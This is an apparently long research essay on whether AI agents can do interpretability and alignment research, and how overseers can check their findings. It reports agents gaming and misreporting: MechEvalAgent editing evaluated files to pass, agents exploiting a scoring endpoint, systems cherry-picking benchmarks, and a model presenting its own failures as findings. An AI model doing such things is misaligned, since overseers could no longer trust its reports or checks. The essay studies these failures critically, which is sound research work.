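Trehan and Chopra tried a standard that doesn't depend on popularity. They gave a model a project's goal and results and asked it to choose between two next steps, one from the project's own authors and one from a similar paper. Each pair was shown in both orders, and the eight models chose the authors' step both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs. That is well above chance, but always picking the option whose wording was closer to the project would have scored 80%. Trehan and Chopra also acknowledge that the authors' step is not necessarily the best one.

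Benchmark results, which Mule and colleagues used, largely avoid the objection because an unfashionable method can still score well. But they work only for questions that already have a benchmark, so the need for a score returns.

### When the agent has to choose the question

The results are much weaker when the agent isn't given a problem. In Kanke's *rTaste* study, agents proposed five follow-up experiments and ranked them. The judging models rated the agent's top choice best in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Its advantage over the experiment the agent wrote first was only 3 points, with an interval from −8 to 15.

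A likely reason, Kanke found, is that agents tended to write the obvious experiment first and then ranked the experiments largely in the order they had written them. On one paper, all eight set-ups of the four larger models began with the same check of the same argument. Reading the code and searching the literature did not measurably help either. The agents predicted the outcomes of their experiments no better than a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five short descriptions.

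The agents knew that the ranking had no consequences, because all five experiments would run. An agent that could run only one might think harder about which to choose.

Zhong and colleagues compared agents' proposals with the papers researchers went on to publish and found that the usual remedies helped little. Using up to 17 times as many agents still left them well below the human level. The two models, out of six, that had finished training before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than newer models that might have seen the papers. In blind comparisons, experts judged the proposals closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in likelihood of success.

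In a political science test, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that recent models outperformed a leading political scientist's published papers in study design, but seldom in choice of question.

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, using the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the requirements in the October 2026 round. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning these into runnable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A year earlier, Goodfire's agents had similarly mistaken bugs for breakthroughs.

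Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to grade its own research would not have revealed these weaknesses.

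### What kind of feedback interpretability can offer

The simplest explanation that reconciles these results is that models acquire judgement where outcomes can be scored. TasteVal and the leaderboard study fit this well. The studies where agents chose the question fit it too, but they used weaker measures, such as other models' opinions or what researchers happened to publish, so some of the apparent gap could come from the measurement.

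A score is not always enough, either. Epoch asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents could measure their progress, and they spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique gave. Models seem to do well when trying known ideas in a sensible order will eventually succeed, and badly when the task needs a new idea.

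Interpretability researchers can score some results, such as how much of a behaviour a circuit reproduces or how strongly a feature steers the output. In TasteVal the agent cannot change the scoring program, but in circuit analysis the researcher chooses the metric and the contrasting input, and the score depends heavily on both. When Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names instead of zeros, they were deciding what the score should mean. An agent that learned to raise such a score would not thereby learn to choose a good one, and might learn to choose one that is easy to raise.

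One way round this is to let agents practise on networks whose workings are already known, such as the 84 small transformers that Khan and colleagues used. An agent could propose an explanation and find out at once whether it was right, which would give it feedback on the step that papers describe least. But what it learned might not carry over to ordinary models, just as Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the artificial circuits did not.

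The other way is to record researchers' verdicts and train models on them. Gong and colleagues needed only about 2,100 to 5,600 examples for each field, and training one of their small models cost about $10. Collecting the examples would be harder. A laboratory would have to record which experiments its researchers considered, which they rejected and, ideally, which conclusions still held a year later. That last record matters most, because a model could then learn from what turned out to be true as well as from what colleagues liked. In the test on AI safety proposals, including a handful of researchers' verdicts in the prompt helped models only slightly, but nobody has tried training on thousands of them.

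### Judgement that nobody can read

A model that learned this way might judge experiments well without being able to explain how. Gong and colleagues' most accurate models output only a label. Models that reason first also produce an explanation, but it may not be what led to the verdict. The version that learned to reason about management pitches sometimes gave a final answer that differed from the tier its written reasoning supported.

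People also make good judgements they can't explain. The physicist in Glasgow could judge the right amount of grease by eye but could not say how much it was, and his colleagues could rely on him because his measurements worked. A laboratory could likewise rely on a trained judge's record. Gong and colleagues found that their models' confidence was a useful guide. On the tenth of pitches where the models were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time on average. Such a record shows how often a model has been right on familiar cases, but it is less help with a proposal unlike those cases.

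An instruction file is easier to correct than a trained judge. Anyone can open the SAELens file, find the sentence about neurons responding to several kinds of context, check it against newer work and change it. In a trained judge, the same belief would show up only as a slight preference for some proposals over others, mixed in with everything else the model had learned. To find it, someone would have to test the judge on pairs of proposals that differ only in this respect, or look for the preference in its activations. Searching the activations is itself interpretability research, and it would take the same judgement that the laboratory had hoped to get from the model.

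## How can an overseer tell whether an agent's finding is sound?

Whether an agent gets its judgement from a file or from training, someone has to decide whether to believe its reports. Repeating the experiment is the obvious test, but it doesn't always settle the matter. In the early 1970s, six groups of physicists tried and failed to repeat a famous result, and they still had to argue about what their failure meant.

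### The search for gravitational waves

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. In the late 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected some. His detectors were aluminium bars that should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes, and he looked for moments when two separate bars responded together. According to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, his detection rate was about 1,000 times what physicists expected from the theory. Six other groups found nothing.

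In *The book, the author, the community and expertise*, Collins (2016) describes going from laboratory to laboratory as a graduate student, for eight interviews in 1972 and 14 more in 1975 and 1976. He saw that a failure to detect waves could mean that there were none or that the detector was not good enough. To decide, physicists had to know whether a good detector would find waves, which was the question in dispute. This is the experimenter's regress, in which people trust a result because the experiment was competent and judge the experiment competent because it gave the right result. Collins traces the problem to skill, because the only direct sign that someone has performed a skilled task properly is that they got the right result. This problem did not arise with the TEA laser, because everyone could see when one was working.

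By about 1975 almost no physicist believed Weber, although he defended his result until he died in 2000. Collins regards the negative results as ambiguous, since each group could have blamed its own lack of skill. The physicist Richard Garwin published the first unambiguous denial, and others followed. In Collins's account, no technical criterion could end the argument, so physicists settled it by negotiation, influenced by their careers and interests.

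### The case for ordinary checks

The philosopher Allan Franklin disagrees. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998, revised with Slobodan Perović in 2023), he argues that the physicists had good technical reasons for rejecting Weber's claim. Weber's critics had exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed each other's results. They had also calibrated their detectors by injecting pulses of known energy, which they could detect but Weber, using his own method of analysis, could not. Weber argued that real waves might produce longer pulses, which his method would detect better, so the critics ran his method on their own data and searched for long pulses, but still found nothing.

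Weber had also made mistakes. He admitted that an error in his program had produced false coincidences between his detectors. He once reported coincidences between two detectors whose data had been taken four hours apart.

Collins does not accept the calibration as independent evidence. An injected pulse is a stand-in for a gravitational wave, so a detector that finds the pulse might still miss the wave. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin grants that this case is unusual, because in most experiments nobody has reason to doubt the stand-in. Franklin's argument about Weber is still stronger than Collins's, because the four-hour mistake counts against Weber's result whatever gravitational waves are like.

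They agree more than they seem to about whether anyone could write the judgement down. Franklin says that the physicists applied no formal rules, such as one that discredits an experiment after four errors but not three. He lists strategies, including calibration, independent confirmation and ruling out other explanations, but says that no fixed combination guarantees a correct result. An instruction file could contain the whole list, but an agent or its overseer would still have to decide which strategies a particular claim needs and how much weight to give each result.

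Some judgements do become rules. In the 1960s, particle physicists informally accepted a bump in their data as a new particle if it stood three standard deviations above the background. Chance produces such a bump in 0.27% of the places one looks. After someone pointed out how many graphs were being plotted each year, physicists raised the threshold to four, which chance reaches in 0.0064% of places. In 1,000 places, chance would produce about 2.7 false discoveries under the old rule and 0.06 under the new one. An agent can easily look in 1,000 places overnight, so its overseer needs to know how many comparisons it made as well as the size of the reported effect.

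### An author without a reputation

Physicists also considered who was making a claim. Nautilus describes how a scientist's record affects whether anyone investigates a surprising result. At first, Weber was credible enough that six groups tried to repeat his work. An important criticism of that work was that his signal depended on the threshold he had chosen. In 1976 he published evidence that it did not, but by then he had lost his credibility on the subject and nobody answered. Physicists in Glasgow kept trusting the Russian figures after weeks of poor results because they had watched Checkhov work.

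Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that trust in people's explanations depends on a kind of accountability that agents lack. People who give unreliable explanations lose credibility, and colleagues can question them and exclude them for misconduct. An agent has no career to lose, and its answers to questions may not reflect how it reached its result.

This is a little too strong, because a laboratory can give an agent a track record by running it on hundreds of problems with known answers. Mo also proposes lighter supervision for agents that people have tested extensively in a field. But the record applies only to the model and instructions that were tested, and the laboratory may replace both within months.

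An overseer also can't rely on how a write-up reads. The gravitational-wave physicists whom Collins and Thorne describe recognised a fringe paper partly this way, but a language model can describe a botched experiment in the style of a good paper.

However, an agent's overseer can have a more complete record of the work than the Glasgow team had of Checkhov's. Mo recommends that research software log every prompt, output and decision automatically. Mo cites Luo and colleagues, who evaluated two automated research systems and found that the systems sometimes chose favourable benchmarks or selected the best result after the fact. These faults were easy to miss in the finished paper and became apparent only with the logs and code.

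In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. With only the final code, a reader can't tell whether the reported result was the first attempt or the best of fifty.

### Testing agents against published explanations

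One way to give an interpretability agent a track record is to have it explain circuits that human researchers have already explained. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this with six circuits from earlier studies:

| Task | Model | Circuit | Groups of parts with one role |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
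| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Years after a start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| What is in which box | Llama-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and 20 example prompts. For each component, it could look at attention patterns, translate internal states into vocabulary tokens, and patch in values from prompts it wrote itself. In each round, it read the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses, and chose new experiments. It settled on a description after an average of 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 judged which published explanation each description matched.

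The agent did fairly well, but so did a much simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and wrote its descriptions, without choosing any experiments. The comparison was based only on the final answers, so the agent got no credit for testing whether its ideas held for new kinds of prompts, for instance by replacing people's names with company names.

The published answers were also not reliable enough to serve as an answer key. Researchers had described one head in Pythia as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that gave the published description would have scored higher than one that accurately described the head's behavior.

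A third problem was that Claude could answer from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked it what it knew about the circuit for "John gave a drink to", it listed individual heads and their published roles without running anything. During the experiments, it had not mentioned recognising the task. Most of its descriptions avoided the paper's vocabulary, and they contained mistakes, so an overseer reading them would have had little reason to suspect that Claude already knew the answer.

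To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted the results:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's score barely changed at lower noise levels but dropped substantially once α passed 0.7. If Claude were only reciting, its score would have stayed high even at α = 1, where no real data remain, so it needed the data to some extent. The steady scores below 0.7 could mean that Claude filled the gaps from memory, or that enough of the pattern was still visible through the noise.

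### A measure that needs no answer key

Haklay and colleagues also tried to evaluate explanations without using human ones. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They exchanged the weights that control where each head attends, then separately those that control what it writes, and combined the effects:

distance = ½ (√*J*₁ + √*J*₂)

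*J*₁ and *J*₂ measure how far the model's predicted probabilities move after each exchange. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single reading, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
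| The same task, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated systems did better than chance on every task but usually worse than the published groups. Results varied a lot between runs. On acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, well above the published grouping's score, so the measure could help an overseer choose among several runs.

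But the measure tests only the grouping. An agent that grouped three heads correctly but misdescribed what they do would score the same as one that also described them correctly. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept and say it does not solve all the problems they found.

### An agent that runs the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent, MechEvalAgent, that evaluates interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. It works through a checklist with three criteria:

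- **Coherence:** the plan, code, results and conclusions match, the effects are more than marginal, and the report gives some measure of uncertainty.
- **Reproducibility:** the code runs and does what the report describes. The same model then repeats the experiment in a new session, and its figures should be within 5% of the originals. It can see the plan and code but not the report, so it cannot copy the conclusions.
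- **Generalisability:** the finding holds for at least one example on a new model and one on new data, and any new method works on a similar task.

MechEvalAgent was tested on 30 pieces of research. In ten, an agent had tried to replicate a known study. In another ten, an agent had investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were published projects by human researchers. One human expert evaluated each piece with the same checklist, which took 2.2 hours on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour on agents' work and about an hour on the human projects.

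MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checklist items. It found 67 of the 87 issues the experts had found and another 51 they had missed. Versions that could not run the code, or could read only the report, agreed with the experts about 45% of the time.

Some of the faults were serious. One agent claimed that its results "strongly supported" the hypothesis about "John gave a drink to", although its circuit achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. Another agent presented a circuit as important even though disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. A third calculated its main metric on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The human expert found nothing wrong with that study, but the replication used the full dataset and got 0.72 instead of 0.66. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*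 (2025), Chenhao Tan, who worked on MechEvalAgent, describes an agent whose "validation" only checked whether components were on a list.

The experts also caught problems that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, one agent reported a neuron's effect as an average over a whole multilingual task, but the figure came only from the translation part.

The agreement figure is less impressive than it sounds because MechEvalAgent passed about three-quarters of all checklist items and the experts reported fewer issues than it did. An evaluator that passed everything would probably have agreed with the experts more than three-quarters of the time. The 67 out of 87 figure is more informative. Some of the disagreements are minor. For example, MechEvalAgent often flagged repeated blocks of code that the experts considered acceptable.

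### Who evaluates the evaluator?

When MechEvalAgent reports a fault that the expert did not, either the expert overlooked something or MechEvalAgent is wrong. Agreement with experts cannot settle which, so the experimenter's regress returns. Bai and colleagues had the experts rate MechEvalAgent's evaluations, and the ratings averaged above 4.7 out of 5. But the experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one judged each project, so the study does not show how often two experts would have agreed.

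Checking the code can settle some disagreements, though. In one case the expert criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 medium without justification, but the code showed that it would switch models only after a loading failure. Franklin's reply to Collins works well here because anyone can read the code.

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked changes. They also ran each evaluation three times and failed an item if any run failed it. The runs sometimes disagreed, which they attributed partly to the agent avoiding negative verdicts when the checklist was ambiguous. Tan said of the project that "we also do not know how to evaluate a MechEvalAgent".

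An overseer could plant faults in sound studies and count how many the evaluator finds, much as Weber's critics tested their detectors by injecting pulses. Collins's objection applies here too, because planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they test agents on small networks built from known programs.

### When experts get the lowest score

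During a research programme in autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined the automatic descriptions of SAE features and the scores that other models give them. They began with Delphi, a widely used program from the research group EleutherAI that produces both. They inspected its explanations of 50 features in Gemma-2-2B and judged that 19 of them, or 38%, failed:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
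- Seven described the input when the feature was really about what the model would write next.
- Two were factually wrong.
- Three were unclear or too long.

They then built an agent that could write test sentences, steer the model and revise its explanation. They compared its explanations of 27 features with ones that human interpretability researchers wrote using similar tools, and used three scores. For "detection", a language model uses the explanation to predict which sentences activate the feature. For "fuzzing", it judges whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature. The third score compares numerical representations of the texts.

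| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Third score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts had the best score on only one feature. For another feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation added that the feature also responds to "thus far" and to part of "to date", and it scored 59%. A third feature seemed to respond when the next word was likely to concern applications. The expert's explanation said so and scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

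Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the qualifications in an expert's explanation confuse the model that applies it. Automated methods often concentrate on a feature's strongest activations, which tend to look tidy, but more than 98% of activations are weaker and much messier. An expert who tries to cover the weaker ones writes an explanation that is more accurate but harder to apply.

They also see weak evidence of a ceiling on the scores, because many features may have no clean description. That may be true of some features, but it does not explain the score of the feature about applications, because detection tests how well an explanation predicts the input, but the expert was explaining the output.

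The evidence that the experts were right is limited. Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria for a good explanation, and the experts wrote their explanations to meet them. If a language model can't use an explanation to predict anything, some human readers might struggle with it too. A fairer test would have people use each explanation in turn to predict both what activates a feature and what steering with it does.

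The scores also shaped the agent's behaviour. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its explanation 45 times for a gain of about 2%. It rarely used steering, which could have revealed output-related features, because its results did not improve the score. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one outscored both the agent and Delphi. An overseer who looked only at the scores would have chosen the script and dismissed the experts.

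### Which checks fit in a file

Several of these checks can become instructions for a second agent, but each leaves something for a person to decide:

| Check | What a file can require | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | A new session without the report, with figures within 5% | Whether the code measures what the claim is about |
| Compare claim with code | Every experiment in the report exists in the code | Whether a flaw undermines the conclusion |
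| Hold out data | Test on prompts the agent has never seen | Whether they differ from the old ones in ways that matter |
| Count the attempts | Log every run and comparison | How much to discount a result found after many attempts |
| Test for memory | Ask for the answer before any experiment | Whether a plausible guess came from reading or reasoning |
| Use a control | Compare with random components or contrasting prompts | Whether this was the right control |

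The first four checks would catch many of the faults that Goodfire and Bai et al. found in agents' work. They take little effort, and an overseer doesn't need research taste to compare a figure of −4.2% with the words "strongly supported".

Choosing the right control is much harder to specify. MechEvalAgent's checklist requires the report to justify its main design choices, but a fluent agent can write a justification for almost anything. No item covers whether a different control would have changed the conclusion. In the Portuguese task, translations were a sensible control, but the fault in the expert's feature showed up only with GPT-5.6 Sol's English paragraph about Portuguese. A file can include an instruction to list three rival explanations and test each one, but the overseer has to notice if the important one is missing.

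Overseers will have to ration this attention, because at 2.2 hours per project a researcher could fully check only three or four a day. Mo proposes automated checks for everything, human inspection of a random sample and of anything the checks flag, and full review where a claim has high stakes. Bai and colleagues suggest disagreement between repeated runs of the evaluator as one useful flag. The random sample matters too, because a study with the wrong control can pass every automated check in every run.

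## What does this mean for automating alignment research?

Interpretability is one part of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Laboratories want agents to do more of this research, mainly to keep pace with model development. Agents already do much of the work of building new models. If alignment research stays at human speed, people will have less and less time to study each model before the next one arrives.

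Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. METR, an independent group that measures AI capabilities, then spent 11 weeks examining the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most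 informative.

Anthropic says automating alignment research becomes important for keeping up with this. It has published two experiments in which agents did alignment research largely on their own.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and some of their corrections will be wrong. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a small version of this problem, with a weak model in the place of the human supervisor. The weak model judges which of two chat responses people would prefer, and a stronger model has to learn from these imperfect verdicts. The score is the performance gap recovered:

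PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

where *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the accuracy of the student that learned with its help, and *c* is the accuracy that the same student reaches with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. One agent used interpretability in a method that scored 0.93. It searched the strong model's layers, without using any labels, for a direction that separated better responses from worse ones. The direction alone didn't show which end meant "better", so the agent chose the end that agreed with the teacher more often. It then trained the student mostly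 on examples where the direction and the teacher agreed.

The comparison favours the agents because the two people only tuned existing methods and worked far fewer hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance and kept the one that scored highest. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

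Results on new data are therefore better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer programs, still twice the human result. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on programs worse. Wen and colleagues also applied a method that had scored 0.78 in the experiment to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they applied it poorly, but also warn that agents' methods tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models the agents used to find them.

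### Ten faults that already had benchmarks

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and complying with harmful requests in disguise. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed:

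closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which discouraged specialising in one test. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another would score 20%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 42.5%. If a method made no progress on one of the benchmarks, its combined score would be zero.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke the behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is much better evidence of transfer than the April study offered.

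For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven behaviours for which the researchers submitted one. But the researchers could not see a score and try again, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, random error alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and researchers closed 20%. But the 20% is an average over six proposals, and the agents' best method beat the best of those by only about a fifth.

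According to the summary, the fixes also did not degrade the models' capabilities. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if its scores on general tests fell by a statistically clear amount, but with their sample sizes, only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points would count. On a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten winning methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten still passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that passing rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. An agent working to raise the benchmark score has no reason to avoid a loss that the rule permits.

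In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had already received some alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the gap was measured with the simulated conversations, and this time the agent was optimising for them directly, so they were no longer an independent test.

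### How much direction did people give?

People chose the problems, models and scoring in both studies, and in the April study they also supplied the data. Beyond that, they gave surprisingly little help, and more help sometimes led to worse results.

In April, each of the nine agents received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and finished at almost three times the human score, well short of 0.97. But when Wen and colleagues prescribed a workflow (propose ideas, plan, write code, run a small test, train, analyse), the agents did worse than with none. Without a workflow, they first ran a quick experiment to check the assumption behind an idea, whereas the fixed steps pushed them into full training. Giving them a long list of specific ideas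 prepared in advance also worked badly. These observations come from development runs, not a controlled comparison, but they are evidence against instruction files that set out research as a sequence of steps.

In August, Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human researcher's idea to begin with and let 30 others choose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless to agents. The agents could do without a researcher's advice partly because every run began with a survey of the published literature, which gave them other researchers' ideas. In a single run on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the score from 29.4% to 20.7%.

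### Questions without a score

Both teams deliberately chose problems with a numerical score. Anthropic calls the April problem unusually well suited to automation, and another version of the August paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). This choice is sensible in an experiment, but a laboratory planning its research has the same incentive. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. A laboratory can therefore buy hundreds of attempts at a question that has a benchmark, but must wait for a person to work on one that doesn't. Results will accumulate on problems that have scores, and the field could drift towards those problems without anyone deciding that they matter more.

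Even before they had agents, interpretability researchers often chose to study behaviours that were easy to define. Wen and colleagues expect automation to help with this, because researchers can spend the time they save on well-specified problems on vaguer and riskier work. That could happen, but some of the saved time will go into building benchmarks for the agents and checking their output. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

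The drift could do real damage if measurable problems leave out much of what makes a model safe, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, but their judgement is systematically wrong on others. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research contains many tasks of this second kind. Developers can test a model's mathematical ability directly, but they can't safely give a powerful model the opportunity to do serious harm to find out whether it would. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and readings of the model's internal states, and then judge what the results show.

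Someone also has to combine the evidence, which is difficult when studies share assumptions. Suppose ten interpretability studies each have a 20% chance of missing a model's hidden aims. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that hidden aims don't appear as directions in the model's activations, and that all ten studies rely on the assumption that they do. The chance that all ten miss is then at least 5%, however many more studies of this type the agents run.

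Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to catch in agents' work than in people's. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice, and copies of one model share blind spots. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under study that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues base this argument on how training works and did not measure how often reviewers miss each kind of error. Chen and colleagues reply that their own set-up is safer because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. The benchmark removes one human judgement, but a person still had to decide that it measures deception.

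### Six tasks in interpretability

In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Yongjun Zhang (2026) describes every stage of a research project as having some tasks to delegate to AI agents and some to keep. Zhang classifies tasks by codifiability, meaning how far explicit rules can describe them, and by how much tacit knowledge they need. Running a regression is highly codifiable and needs little tacit knowledge, so an agent can do it. Zhang would never delegate judging what a field currently finds interesting, because that is hard to codify and needs a lot of tacit knowledge.

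Zhang wrote about social science. The table applies Zhang's two dimensions to interpretability and adds a column on whether anything scores the result.

| Task | Codifiability | Tacit knowledge needed | Is there a score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch every component in turn | High | Low | Yes |
| Find the SAE feature for a given concept | High | Medium | Partly |
| Describe what a component does | Medium | Medium | Only where the answer is known |
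| Choose the next experiment towards a fixed goal | Low | High | Yes |
| Choose the metric and the contrasting input | Medium | High | No |
| Decide whether a behaviour deserves study | Low | Very high | No |

The three columns agree for most rows but differ on choosing the next experiment. Zhang's scheme would treat this as planning, where the agent suggests options and the researcher chooses. Yet agents chose well in both Anthropic studies and in TasteVal, the test in which models competed with experts on the same computing budget. These results are hard to reconcile with Zhang's view that AI systems have no access to tacit knowledge at all, and the last column fits them better. If the last column is right, a laboratory that wants to delegate a task doesn't always need a written account of how to do it, but it does need a reliable way to recognise success.

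It might become possible to score some interpretability tasks. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system that lets experts question a model's decisions. When a doctor questions a diagnosis, for example, an agent finds the internal features behind it and explains them in medical terms. If the doctor spots a false assumption, the agent compares several ways of editing the model, applies one and checks for side effects. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it enables the expert to catch errors, which can be counted. The system is still a research plan. It would help least with the question that worries Bowkis and colleagues, whether a model has hidden aims, because no expert knows the answer in advance.

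### Can many attempts replace taste?

Anthropic suggests that agents may not need taste, because running many cheap experiments could find what a researcher with good judgement would have found. This could even work better than taste. Wen and colleagues report that agents succeeded in many directions that the team itself had expected to fail. A researcher who trusted that expectation would never have tried them. One of the methods, which the team describes as alien, keeps the training examples whose labels fit the strong model's own internal grouping of similar texts, and it scored 0.75.

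However, agents can make many attempts that are all similar. In the August study, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the winning methods became more unusual than the human proposals. In the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

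A bigger difficulty is recognising which results are good. Suppose that agents try 1,000 methods, of which ten work, and that a check accepts 90% of the good methods and 5% of the bad. It will accept nine good methods and about 50 bad ones, so only 15% of the accepted methods work. Making ten times as many attempts wouldn't change that share, but a check that accepted only 0.1% of bad methods would raise it to about 90%. So making many attempts can replace taste in proposing ideas only if the check very rarely accepts bad methods. And agents that see the results of the check will look for ways to get around it, as they did in April.

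Results from tasks without a clear score support the same conclusion. Models proposed sound follow-up experiments but could hardly pick the best one, and their research proposals remained well below the human level even with more agents. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck may move from generating ideas to evaluating them.

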